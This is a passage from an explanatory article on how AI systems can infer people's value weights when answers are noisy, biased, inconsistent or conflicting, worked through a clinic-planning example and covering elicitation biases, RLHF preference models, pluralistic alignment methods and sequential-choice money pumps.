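Suppose the person at the clinic answered the first question wrongly and w is really 0.2. At that weight, a gain of 0.7 in waiting time is worth 0.14 and a gain of 0.3 in equality is worth 0.24, so they should have chosen the second option. Because they chose the first, the system restricts w to values of at least 0.3.

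| View | Choice | What the region promised | Result at w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Rejects D | B is better than D | B is better by 0.004 |
| Maximin | C | Value of at least 0.42 | Value of 0.42 |
| Minimax regret | A | Regret of at most 0.36 | Regret of 0.54 |
| Uniform average | A | Average value of 0.55 | Value of 0.2 |
| Asking "A or B?" | B | No regret | No regret |

The minimax regret guarantee fails because A's regret is largest at the lower end of the region, which is the end the mistake moved. C's guarantee still holds, but only because C scores the same on both criteria. When the clinic measured equality from a wider gap, maximin chose A with a guaranteed value of 0.65, but A would be worth only 0.6 at w = 0.2. Asking works here as long as the person answers the second question correctly.

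### Biases in stated weights

A single wrong answer may be due to chance, but some errors push many people's weights in the same direction. *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making* (Weber and Borcherding, 1993) surveys the early research on these errors.

One such error is that people adjust their weights too little when the range of a scale changes. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* found this error, and *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* found it for two other methods. A weight of 0.6 on waiting time should fall to about 0.43 when the scale ends at 15 days instead of 30, but a person may say "between 0.55 and 0.65" in both cases. The system would convert the answer for the 15-day scale to between 0.71 and 0.79 on the 30-day scale, a narrow region that excludes the right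 weight of 0.6.

A criterion also tends to get more total weight when someone splits it into parts. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, ran one of the first experiments on this. In a later experiment, reported in Pöyhönen (1998), *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, participants gave two criteria average weights of 0.47 and 0.53. With the first criterion split into two parts and the second into four, the average totals were 0.36 and 0.64. Results varied widely between participants, though. One participant's totals hardly changed, and splitting could also lower a criterion's weight.

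*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* suggests that the bias arises because people start from equal weights and don't move far enough away from them. Suppose someone's right weights are 0.7 on waiting time and 0.3 on equality, and they always move three quarters of the way from equal weights to the right ones. They give equality 0.35. If the system splits equality into two parts, they start from a third for each of the three criteria and give equality 0.39 in total.

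Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) point out in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that when weights are based on rankings, splitting an objective can change the result even if the person makes no mistake. If the person ranks waiting time above equality, the rank-order centroid gives equality a weight of 0.25. If equality is split into two parts and the person ranks both below waiting time, their centroid weights add up to 0.39. The ranking is correct both times, so the region still contains the right weights, but equality's average weight across the region has risen.

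Different elicitation methods also give different weights. *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights* (Schoemaker and Waid, 1982) compared five methods and found that the weights differed although the methods ranked the options similarly. In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, 200 people used four methods to weight criteria for choosing a nuclear waste site. The weights from the method that puts a price on each criterion didn't correlate with those from the other three.

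The choice of method can change the decision too. In *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997), 407 people, mostly students, each named three jobs they might take and two to five criteria for judging them. They then weighted their criteria by five methods. For 31 per cent of participants, the recommended job depended on the method.

The analytic hierarchy process, which turns phrases such as "strongly more important" into numbers, stood out most among the methods. In one group, it made the top criterion's weight 3.9 times the second's on average, while the same people gave a ratio of 1.3 when they stated weights directly. With two criteria, those ratios would mean a top weight of 0.80 or 0.57. Other groups were given the same phrases with smaller numbers assigned to them, such as 2.33 instead of 5 for "strongly more important", and used each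 phrase about as often. The conversion table therefore had a large effect on the weights. If an AI assigns its own number to "much more important", the weights it infers may likewise depend heavily on that number. It is safer to conclude only that one weight is larger than the other.

Even the direction of a question can affect the weight inferred from the answer. Suppose closing the whole gap between districts is worth 15 days of waiting to the person, so that w is 2/3. If the system asks how many days saved would be as good as closing the gap, they may work up from zero and stop too early, at 10 days, which implies a w of 0.75. If it asks how much of the gap would have to close to match 10 days saved, the right answer is two thirds, but they may stop at half, which implies 0.6. Treating either answer as exact would exclude the right weight, but the range from 0.6 to 0.75 contains it.

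*Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) tested this kind of error with 336 people who compared apartments by rent, commute and distance to the shops. Each person answered some tradeoff questions built around their most important criterion and others around their least important. The choice of criterion significantly affected the weights, and combining both kinds of question reduced the bias.

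### When answers contradict each other

Some errors show up as contradictions between answers. Suppose the person at the clinic next chooses a gain of 0.2 in equality over a gain of 0.8 in waiting time. This implies that w is at most 0.2, but their first answer implied that w is at least 0.3. No weight fits both answers, so the feasible region is empty.

Contradictions become more common as criteria are added. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen measured them with an index that runs from 0, for perfectly consistent answers, to 1, for answers so inconsistent that the weights could be anything. For tradeoff questions, the index averaged 0.15 with three criteria and 0.29 with five.

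One remedy is to ask the person to withdraw or change some of their statements. Salo and Hämäläinen note that this can wait until the questions are over, but that people may not want to go back, and that withdrawing one statement casts doubt on the rest. A program can instead remove as few statements as possible, though it may remove the ones the person is surest of. In the clinic, removing either the first answer or the third would be enough, so the program can't choose between them by counting statements. Removing the first leaves weights up to 0.2, where B or D is best, while removing the third leaves the original region, where A may be best.

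The system can also prevent contradictions by showing the person what their earlier answers imply before they give a new one. Salo and Hämäläinen point out that the system must then work out the implications for anything the person might want to say next. A more serious drawback is that this makes answers consistent without making them right. If the first answer was a mistake, the system would tell the person that they prefer the shorter wait, and they might go along with it, which would prevent the contradiction that was the only sign of the mistake.

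The third remedy is the margin of error δ from the heart transplant study. If the person chooses x over y, the constraint becomes

v(x, w) − v(y, w) ≥ −δ.

The three answers then require w to be at least 0.3 − δ, at most 0.8 + δ and at most 0.2 + δ. The smallest margin that allows any weight is 0.05, and it allows only 0.25. Sun and colleagues similarly fit weights to conflicting tradeoff answers by minimizing the largest violation. The smallest workable margin is a good measure of how badly the answers conflict, but the single weight it produces looks far more precise than the evidence justifies. A margin of 0.1 allows weights from 0.2 to 0.3, which better reflects the uncertainty.

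### What a margin costs

A wider region weakens the guarantees. The table returns to the clinic's two original answers.

| Margin | Region for w | Minimax regret choice | Its largest regret | Largest regret of the best lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 to 0.8 | A | 0.36 | 0.216 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 to 0.85 | C | 0.43 | 0.263 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.9 | C | 0.48 | 0.309 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 to 1 | C | 0.58 | 0.404 |

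A system can use the same calculation to see how large an error would change each conclusion. Minimax regret selects A until the margin passes 0.025. B dominates D until the margin passes about 0.13. Maximin selects C at every margin in the table. The uniform average selects A at every margin in the table, because the region grows equally at both ends and its centre stays at 0.55.

The heart transplant study gives some idea of how large a margin should be. With a margin of 0.05, the weights that Zilberstein and colleagues fitted agreed with 87.1 per cent of choices on the extra questions, not counting answers of "too close to call". Even at the rate of agreement they found with a margin of 0.1, two or three answers out of 40 would exclude the fitted weights. In their simulations, the algorithm's target error in the weights was 0.05, measured as a distance between vectors of length 1. With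 noise of up to 0.1 in the answers, the error grew to several times that target but stayed below 0.35.

A few answers will fall outside any reasonable margin, and a probability model handles these better than firm limits do. Suppose we use the Boltzmann model of noisy choice with β at 5 and start with every w from 0 to 1 equally likely. After the clinic's two answers, the probability that w lies outside the range from 0.3 to 0.8 is still about 37 per cent. The mean is about 0.53, so a system that averages would still choose A, but its probabilities would show that the region might be wrong. These figures depend on β, which somebody has to estimate.

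### When the value model is wrong

Even if the answers are accurate, the formula used to interpret them can be wrong. An additive formula is valid only if the value of a gain on one criterion doesn't depend on the other criteria. Pöyhönen says that this condition often fails and that most analysts don't check it.

Suppose the clinic's person cares more about short waits when districts are equal, so that the product of the two scores adds to a plan's value. With w at 0.55, A and B are each worth 0.55 and C is worth about 0.60. This preference can't be inferred from the person's two answers, because each compared a gain on one criterion alone with a gain on the other alone, so the product was always zero. E-admissibility therefore excludes C, the best plan, even though the region contains the right w.

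A missing criterion causes a similar error. Suppose travel distance has a weight of 0.2, and the person divides the other 0.8 between waiting time and equality in the ratio 0.55 to 0.45. If A scores 0 on travel and B scores 1, B's weighted total is about 0.57 and A's is 0.44. A system that leaves out travel would rate A higher by 0.09. None of the decision rules prevents this error, because they all use the same incomplete scores.

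The language-model test by Zilberstein and colleagues bears on both problems, because a model could in principle have used participants' written explanations to detect interactions or concerns that the six criteria left out. The table shows how three language models did on the extra questions. The fitted additive weights alone were right on 82.3 per cent of them.

| Method | Range of accuracy across the three language models |
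|---|---|
| Language model with the person's answers and explanations | 64.6–73.1% |
| The same, with the fitted weights as a guide | 72.3–79.2% |
| Fitted weights for clear differences, guided language model for close ones | 74.6–77.7% |

The third method is the most informative because it differs from the additive model only when two results are close in value, which is where interactions or missing concerns should matter most. In those cases, the language models made the predictions worse. But the test was small, with 13 people answering ten questions each, and the best language model predicted only four fewer of the 130 answers correctly than the additive weights did. The test shows that language models found nothing useful beyond the weights, but they may have missed something that a better tool would find. A formula with interactions between criteria, fitted to the same answers, would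 be a better test.

### When the theory of choice is wrong

A system can also misread a choice. Developers often train an AI by showing people two short pieces of behaviour and assuming they prefer the one with the higher total reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a vehicle that moves around a grid.

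In their simplest example, the vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose one path collects two coins in three moves but ends seven moves from the goal, while another collects no coins in three moves and ends three moves away. The first path has the higher total so far, −1 against −3, but the second leads to a better final score, 44 against 42, so a sensible person picks the second. A system that assumes people compare totals so far will conclude that coins are worth nothing or less, which excludes the true value of 1 from the feasible region.

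The researchers taught participants the rewards beforehand, so they could check which theory predicted people's choices. Across four groups given no special guidance, the theory that people judge paths by total reward predicted between 49 and 60 per cent of choices, little better than chance. A rival theory, that people judge each path by how far it falls short of the best decisions available, predicted between 56 and 73 per cent.

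Even 73 per cent is too low for firm constraints. If each answer has a 27 per cent chance of excluding the true reward, and the errors are independent, the true reward remains in the feasible region after ten answers only about 4 per cent of the time.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then tried to make people's choices fit the theories better. Displaying each path's total reward raised the total-reward theory's accuracy from 49 to 75 per cent, and displaying the shortfall raised the rival theory's from 56 to 76 per cent. A real system couldn't do this, because it doesn't know the rewards. Training people worked about as well when they then judged paths in the same setting. Rewording the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised the total-reward theory's accuracy from 55 to 65 per cent, but asking about better decision-making made no clear difference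 to the rival theory's. The training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people in each group.

A better fit didn't always produce a better reward function. When people were trained to compare totals, the rewards inferred from their choices led to worse behaviour than the rewards inferred from untrained people's choices. The trained people also agreed with the rule only moderately, rating it 4.2 on a seven-point scale, while people who learned the rival rule rated theirs 6.3. It therefore seems wiser, where possible, to start from the rule people already follow more closely. The two rules differ mainly for behaviour that unfolds over many steps, so the choice matters more for AI agents than for chatbots trained on single replies.

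### Checks that reveal a wrong region

Methods that choose questions to narrow the region skip any question whose answer the region already implies, even though those are the questions that could expose a mistake. For example, the clinic's region implies that the person would choose a gain of 0.75 in waiting time over a gain of 0.25 in equality. Someone whose w is 0.2 would more likely choose the equality gain, and the system would learn that something was wrong. The system can test the region by asking a few such questions and not using the answers to build it, as the ten extra questions tested the heart transplant weights.

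Repeating a question catches careless slips. In the Boltzmann model with β at 5, a person whose w is 0.2 gets the clinic's first question wrong 38 per cent of the time, so a second try would probably give a different answer. But someone who ignores the range of a scale will make the same mistake every time, so the system has to change the form of the question to catch it. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen recommend asking more questions than the weights strictly require and using more than one method.

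| Possible error | Check | Sign of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Careless answer | Repeat the question later | The answer changes |
| Too little response to range | Ask for weights again with a scale that ends at 15 days | The weights hardly change |
| Splitting | Ask about equality as a whole and in parts | The parts don't add up to the whole |
| Stopping too early | Ask the tradeoff in both directions | The two answers imply different weights |
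| Interacting criteria | Find two equally good outcomes, then improve a third criterion equally in both | The person now prefers one of them |
| Missing criterion | Show whole plans and ask for reasons | The person mentions something the scores leave out |

Sun and colleagues' check for interactions needs at least three criteria. With only two, the clinic system would instead have to check whether the person's choices between whole plans match what the additive formula predicts.

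All these checks compare a person's answers with each other, so they can miss an error that affects every answer alike. To catch such errors, John and Edwards proposed teaching people a set of weights through practice and feedback, then using an elicitation method to recover those weights. Because the researchers know the right weights, they can measure the method's error directly and use it to set a margin for other people. That margin may still be too small for people's own values, which nobody taught them and which they may never have put into numbers.

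A failed check seldom shows which answer to distrust. Until the system finds out, it should widen the region enough to fit both answers and see whether its choice changes. If the person keeps changing their mind about the same tradeoff, the cause may be a conflict between their values rather than an error.

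## Whether the spread is missing knowledge or real conflict

Most of the calculations so far assume that one right weight exists and that the system doesn't know it. But the clinic's range of 0.3 to 0.8 could also describe a person who has no exact weight, or a group whose members have different weights.

| What the range describes | Effect of more questions | Regret from choosing plan A |
|---|---|---|
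| One person's exact weight, unknown to the system | They narrow the range | One true figure between 0 and 0.36 |
| One person who has no exact weight | They may help the person decide, or draw an arbitrary answer | No single figure |
| Several people with different weights | They show who has which weight, but the differences remain | One figure for each person |

### People who have no exact weights

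The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) defines two options as incomparable if neither seems at least as good as the other. Levi explains such cases as unresolved conflict. The person accepts several ways of ranking the options, has found no reason to give any of them up, and may have to act before finding one. Every weight from 0.3 to 0.8 is then permissible for the person, so choosing an E-admissible plan respects their current values.

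Sen separates rankings that are incomplete for now from rankings that will stay incomplete however long the person thinks. An AI can help someone finish the first kind by giving them facts or time. If no complete ranking exists, further questions only press the person for an answer they don't have.

The usual evidence that two options are incomparable is that a small improvement to one doesn't settle the choice. If the person at the clinic can't choose between plans A and B, and still can't when B saves six days instead of three, the two plans weren't tied.

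The philosopher Ruth Chang agrees that in such cases neither option is better and the two aren't equal, but she denies that they are incomparable. *Parity and Comparability* explains that she adds a fourth relation, parity, to "better than", "worse than" and "equally good". Carlson lists some of her examples, such as comparing Mozart with Michelangelo as artists, or a career in accounting with one in skydiving.

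Chang uses a series of small improvements to argue that such options are comparable. Plan A is clearly better than a feeble version of plan B that saves three days and closes only a tenth of the gap between districts. We can improve the feeble version a little at a time until it becomes plan B. If no tiny improvement can turn comparable plans into incomparable ones, A and B are comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable", and that it resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap of sand from being a heap.

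A range of weights also conflicts with Chang's small steps. With weights from 0.3 to 0.8, A beats every such version of B that closes less than about 39 per cent of the gap, but just above that figure the system can't rank the two.

*The small improvement argument* (2008) raises a different objection, that the test can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness, because "better than" may have no sharp boundary, just as "tall" has none. Other philosophers hold that one of the plans is better, and that people mistake their ignorance of the ranking for the absence of one.

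An AI can often act sensibly without settling this dispute. If "better than" is vague, each weight in the range is one acceptable way to make it precise, and asking questions won't reveal a single right one. The AI should then act as it would towards a person with unresolved conflict. If one plan really is better but the person can't know which, there is a true regret that the AI has a reason to limit, but asking the person again still won't help.

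Chang thinks that someone facing options on a par can create a reason to prefer one by committing to it. Parity may therefore give the system an extra reason to let the person choose, since an AI can't make that commitment for them.

### When a person must always pick one option

People who judge responses for AI training usually have to pick one of two, even if they find them incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues show how this can make a rational person look unreliable. They suppose the person has two utility functions, u₁ and u₂, and that each option is better on one of them. To make a forced choice, the person combines them as w·u₁ + (1 − w)·u₂, but w varies from one occasion to the next.

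Their model draws w from a beta distribution with mean t and strength s. A higher s means less variation, and the standard deviation of w, written τ, is about √(t(1 − t)/s). Let d₁ and d₂ be how much better x is than y on each utility function. When s is large,

probability of choosing x ≈ Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ · |d₁ − d₂|) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The top of the fraction is the difference in value at the person's average weight. The bottom is the amount of apparent noise, which is large when the options differ greatly in opposite directions. An observer therefore sees a noisy chooser with a single utility function.

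In the clinic, u₁ and u₂ can be the scores on waiting time and equality. Suppose t is 0.55 and τ is 0.1. For A against B, d₁ is 0.9 and d₂ is −0.9, so the person picks A with probability Φ(0.09/0.18), or 69 per cent. They pick B over D more than 99.9 per cent of the time, although the difference in value is only 0.046. Someone with constant noise who also picked A over B 69 per cent of the time would pick B over D only 60 per cent of the time.

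This affects whether the AI should defer. In the off-switch game, deferring to someone who makes mistakes is never the best choice for an AI that is certain of that person's utility. Here the AI would estimate that A is better than B by 0.09 and treat the 31 per cent of choices that favour B as errors, so it would expect to lose about 0.028 (31 per cent of 0.09) by letting the person decide. But the person made no errors and only resolved the same conflict differently on different days.

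Treating forced choices as firm constraints is no better. If the person picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday, the constraints are w ≥ 0.5 and w ≤ 0.5. The system would set w to exactly 0.5, even though the answers show that the person has no fixed weight.

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that two options are incomparable. The AI then learns several utility functions and compares its actions only by dominance. They prove that no other action dominates deferring to a person who makes no mistakes, even if the AI is certain of all the utility functions.

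If A and B are incomparable, this guarantee removes the AI's reason to overrule the person but gives it no reason to consult them, because imposing A isn't dominated either. The proof also assumes that the person keeps the existing option unless the new one is better. If the clinic already runs plan B, the person would therefore keep B in every unresolved conflict.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment procedures are "flawed from the start" because they force choices. Their model only partly supports this, because w varies around a stable average, which a system could learn and use. The criticism is stronger if a person's weights have no stable average, or if the AI treats its estimate as certain.

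### When the weights belong to different people

Suppose half the clinic's patients have a weight of 0.3 and the other half 0.8. The lowest value in the range is now the value to the worst-off patients, so maximin becomes a principle of fairness. Averaging becomes utilitarianism, which aims for the highest total welfare. Someone can count how many patients hold each view, so the distribution of weights no longer has to be guessed. If 70 per cent of them had a weight of 0.3, the average would be 0.45 and the utilitarian choice would change from A to B.

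Requiring each patient's weights to sum to 1 now involves a moral assumption about how much each patient counts. Multiplying all of one patient's weights by ten wouldn't change that patient's choices, but it would make their gains and losses count ten times as much in the average.

People also gain a reason to exaggerate. Benavoli and colleagues show that a single person has no incentive to deceive an AI that maximises their utility. But if the patients with a weight of 0.3 claimed to have 0.1, the clinic's average would fall from 0.55 to 0.45, and they would get plan B, which they prefer. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that picking a person at random and following their preferences removes this incentive. But in the worst case it achieves almost none of the possible welfare, because it can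 impose a majority's weak preferences on a minority with strong ones.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied the fairness version of maximin to language models. Their method sorts annotators into groups and fits a reward model to each group. Each training step then improves the language model for the group with the lowest reward. They argued that a single reward model fits a group worse when the group's preferences are unusual or its share of the data is small. In one test, GPT-4 simulated the annotators, with ten majority users for every minority user. A single reward model predicted 72 per cent of the majority's choices but only 42 per cent of the minority's.

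On another dataset, GPT-4 preferred the max-min model's responses to the starting model's 57.8 per cent of the time for one group and 55.6 per cent for the other. A model trained on a single reward, with a ten-to-one imbalance between the groups, scored 56 and 45 per cent. The max-min model appears to have learned from equal numbers of both groups, so a fairer comparison is with a single-reward model also trained on equal numbers, which scored 55.9 and 52.6 per cent.

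Later work found that max-min can fail the people it should protect. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated an experiment in which the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. Max-min served the minority poorly until the minority made up about 20 per cent of the population, because a small group provides too little data for an accurate reward model. They instead learn shared traits from everyone's answers, and use each group's own answers only to learn its weights on those traits. This raised win rates by up to 20 per cent. *APPA* (2026) adds that max-min discards the contributions of all but the worst-off group at each step. Its method gives every group some weight throughout training.

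Other methods fall between the average and the worst case. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a family of welfare functions with a parameter ρ and proves that a sufficiently negative ρ gives the max-min result. Power means are a familiar example. For the clinic's two equal groups, they rank plan A highest when ρ is 1 (the ordinary average) and plan C highest when ρ is below about −1.4.

Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise average welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. They prove that this is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. The table applies the idea to the clinic.

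| Aim | Choice | Value to patients with w = 0.3 | Value to patients with w = 0.8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Highest average with a minimum of 0.42 | A with probability 2/3, otherwise B | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Highest minimum, lotteries allowed | A with probability 4/9, otherwise B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Highest minimum, no lotteries | C | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

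With lotteries, a minimum of 0.42 lowers the average by only 0.03, though the lottery's figures are again averages over the draw.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested minimums on preferences fitted to the choices of 2,387 people who had compared language model responses. The utilitarian model and ordinary preference training both left some of these people worse off than random choices would have. A minimum prevented this, but stricter minimums lowered average welfare more. Most of the reduction came from protecting a small number of people. The kind of disagreement varied by subject. On kidney allocation and food donations, people differed mainly in how strongly they held their preferences, while on language model responses and trolley problems they wanted opposite things.

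An AI can avoid some of these conflicts by giving different users different answers, which a clinic that has to run one plan for everyone can't do. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single policy that takes account of which groups a user belongs to, even if the groups overlap. They measure *distortion*, the welfare a group would get from its best fixed lottery over responses divided by the welfare it actually gets. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that treated everyone alike.

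They needed only one simulated comparison per person, but comparisons alone may not show how much people care. Suppose 60 per cent of users would gain 0.1 from response X instead of Y, and the rest would gain 0.5 from Y instead of X. If nobody makes mistakes, X wins the vote although Y gives 0.14 more welfare on average. Brodkey and colleagues show that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

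(β/2) · (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1)

in every case, where β is how reliably people pick the better option. The limit is about 2.5 when β is 5 and about 5 when β is 10. It rises because more reliable choices reveal less about how strongly people feel.

### When the principles themselves conflict

Eckersley (2018), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that some objectives should stay uncertain however much an AI learns from people. He starts from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. One theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, combines four plausible judgements:

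1. Making a very happy population happier still, and adding people whose lives are barely worth living, doesn't make things worse.
2. If enough people join, an equal population of the same total size, with welfare only slightly above that of the newcomers, is at least as good.
3. Making everyone in that equal population slightly happier is an improvement.
4. The original, very happy population is at least as good as this huge one, where welfare is still very low.

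Together, these four judgements imply that the original population is better than itself, so no complete ranking can satisfy them all. Learning from human feedback doesn't help if people hold all four.

Eckersley suggests two ways to build this uncertainty into an AI's objective. The AI could leave some outcomes unranked, but then at least two of the four judgements must become uncertain. If only one were uncertain, the other three would determine it. Alternatively, the AI could assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one judgement, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one must be 25 per cent or more.

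An AI can act more easily when it has probabilities. It can take the option most likely to be best if that option leads by a set margin, and ask for supervision otherwise. If two outcomes are unranked, the AI could do nothing, ask, choose at random or look for a better option, but Eckersley considers none of these ideal.

The argument applies most directly to systems whose decisions affect how many people will exist. It doesn't show that the clinic's weights are uncertain, because the four plans have a consistent ranking at any single weight. Some philosophers reject one of the judgements. Eckersley replies that people disagree so much about which one to reject that it would be irresponsible to build the answer into an AI.

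In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether preferences should be the target of alignment at all. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that these values may have no common scale. They consider learning a reward function suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. Otherwise, they argue, an AI should follow standards that suit its role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone affected has helped to negotiate.

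In the clinic, an agreed standard could rule out plan A because it does nothing about equality, whatever weights individual patients have. But standards don't remove the need for tradeoffs. If a health authority negotiates the rule "equality counts at least half as much as speed", the system still has a range of weights.

### Answers that could separate the explanations

Data with one forced choice per question can fit all these explanations. Asking the same people each question several times would show whether the variation is within people or between them. If each member of a health authority's board gives the same answer every time but the members disagree with each other, the range covers different people's tradeoffs.

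If one person's answers vary, the formula from Benavoli and colleagues suggests another test, which is to halve the gains on both criteria. Someone whose weight varies will choose each option as often as before, because halving both parts of the fraction leaves it unchanged. The person in the earlier example would still favour waiting time 69 per cent of the time. If the variation came from constant noise instead, the figure would fall to 60 per cent, because the options would be closer in value. The test assumes that value is linear in the scores.

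A "no preference" answer helps only if the survey distinguishes "about equally good" from "I can't compare them". The heart transplant survey offered a single such answer, "too close to call", which could mean either. Eckersley notes that systems usually treat such answers as near ties or missing information, even though the person may be torn.

Improvements are more informative if they grow in steps. Suppose someone has an exact weight of 0.5 but can't detect differences in value of 0.05 or less. They can't choose between A and B at first, but will pick B once it saves slightly more than six days. Someone for whom every weight from 0.3 to 0.8 is permissible may not pick B until it saves about 23 days. The six-day version of B is therefore too small an improvement to distinguish them.

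If the tests point to a conflict within one person, the system should stop repeating the question and let them choose between the remaining plans. It shouldn't treat a choice of A as proof that w is above 0.5. If the tests point to disagreement between people, someone with the authority has to decide how far to protect the worst-off when doing so lowers the average, because more data on patients' weights won't settle that.

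## One decision or many

In every comparison so far, the clinic system has chosen only once. In practice it would choose again each month, and a rule applied to each month separately can produce a bad series of choices even if no single choice breaks the rule.

### How unranked swaps lead downhill

Suppose the clinic runs plan A and someone proposes plan B. The person's two answers don't settle which plan is better, so a system that may take any maximal option may switch to B. The next month someone proposes plan A′, which scores 0.95 on waiting time and 0 on equality. A′ beats B 0.76 to 0.26 at w = 0.8 and loses 0.285 to 0.66 at w = 0.3, so the system may switch again. After both switches it has moved from A to A′, which is worse than A at every weight in the region. Patients wait 1.5 days longer than they did under A, with no gain in equality.

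The slide can continue because B doesn't dominate a speed-only plan until that plan saves less than about 9.75 days. In steps of 1.5 days, the system could therefore swap from a plan that saves 30 days down to one that saves 10.5. A wider region would let the savings fall further.

If A, B and A′ had been on the list together, maximality and E-admissibility would both have excluded A′. The problem arises because the AI sees the plans two at a time and forgets the earlier ones.

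Philosophers and economists call such a series a *money pump* when the agent pays for its trades. In the standard example, an agent prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, so it keeps trading in a circle. Anderson and Zachary's example showed that minimax regret can also produce circular preferences in pairwise choices. A system with unranked plans is in a better position, because the region permits each swap but never requires one. Much of the debate about incomplete preferences is over whether that is a good enough defence. Maximin and averaging avoid the problem altogether, because they give each plan a single score and never swap a higher-scoring plan for a lower-scoring one.

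### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, makes a related argument that rational agents can't have sets of probabilities at all. He imagines two bets on a claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The agent knows that it will be offered both in quick succession and will learn nothing about the weather in between. Taking both gains $5 whether or not it rains, so an agent that refuses both gives up a certain $5.

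Suppose the agent's probability of rain ranges from 10 to 80 per cent. The first bet then has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and the second between −$7.50 and $10. Rules like Levi's and Walley's make each bet optional on its own, so they allow the agent to refuse one and then the other. Maximin, applied to one bet at a time, requires it to refuse both. Elga holds that no perfectly rational agent would refuse both, but offers no further argument for readers who disagree.

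The same thing can happen with weights. Suppose the clinic runs plan C and gets two offers. The first adds 0.5 to the score on waiting time and takes 0.4 from equality. The second adds 0.5 to equality and takes 0.4 from waiting time. Each offer is better than C at some weights in the region and worse at others, but together they raise both scores from 0.42 to 0.52. A system that refuses each in turn ends up 0.1 lower at every weight than one that accepts both.

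One way to avoid the problem is to bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, here 45 per cent. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence is too thin to fix a probability, it would be odd for the same evidence to fix the price of a ticket that pays $100 at exactly $45. The objection applies equally to an AI that keeps a region of weights but always acts on the region's centre.

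According to Elga, Levi accepts that an agent may refuse both bets. Levi thinks people have no duty to use the same probabilities for both choices, and that such a duty would make their judgements too rigid over time. In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend maximin against Elga's objection. An agent that follows maximin and looks ahead will take both bets. It takes the first because it can foresee that it would then take the second, which raises its lowest expected value from −$5 to $5.

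Levi's reply is harder to accept when the agent acts for someone else. A person who swaps A for B and then B for A′ may have changed their mind twice. If an AI makes the same swaps, patients wait longer even though nobody has changed their mind.

### What the safeguards cost

| Policy | Runs A, then sees B and A′ | Runs C, then sees the two offers |
|---|---|---|
| Take any undominated option, one offer at a time | May end with A′ | May refuse both |
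| Switch only to a plan that is better at every weight | Keeps A | Refuses both |
| Maximin, one offer at a time | Keeps A | Refuses both |
| Maximin, looking ahead | Keeps A | Accepts both |
| Choose an undominated plan for the whole series and keep to it | Never ends with A′ | Never refuses both |
| Never settle for less than something already turned down | Never ends with A′ | Never refuses both, if it knew of both |
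| Use one fixed weight, w = 0.55 | Keeps A | Accepts both |

Sticking with the current plan is the simplest way to prevent the swaps, but it causes the failure in Elga's bets. It also makes the result depend on which plan the clinic happened to start with.

A system that plans the whole series has to know what is coming. It may also have to take a step that would otherwise be optional. Suppose it plans to refuse the first offer and accept the second. When the second arrives, it has to accept, whereas a system that never saw the first would be free to refuse, even though the plans, the patients and the weights are the same. A critic can fairly ask why a past offer should matter. The best answer is that the system is responsible for the whole series, not only for its last step. It still needs to drop the plan when it learns something relevant, such as a new answer from the person.

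To follow the rule against settling for less than something already turned down, the system only has to remember what it has turned down. Once it has given up A for B, it can't accept A′, which is worse than A. As long as the clinic can keep its current plan, the rule leaves at least one permitted choice. If the current plan becomes impossible and everything left is worse than A, the rule needs an exception. Several copies of the system must also share one record, or one copy could swap A for B and another could swap B for A′.

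This protection still allows the system to go from A to B and then from B to C, because neither A nor B is better than C at every weight. It would then hold a plan that is not the best at any weight. The system could prevent this by requiring that a single weight justify all its choices so far. After the switch from A to B, only weights up to 0.5 would remain, which would rule out C. But the system would then be treating its own arbitrary choice as if the person had expressed a preference.

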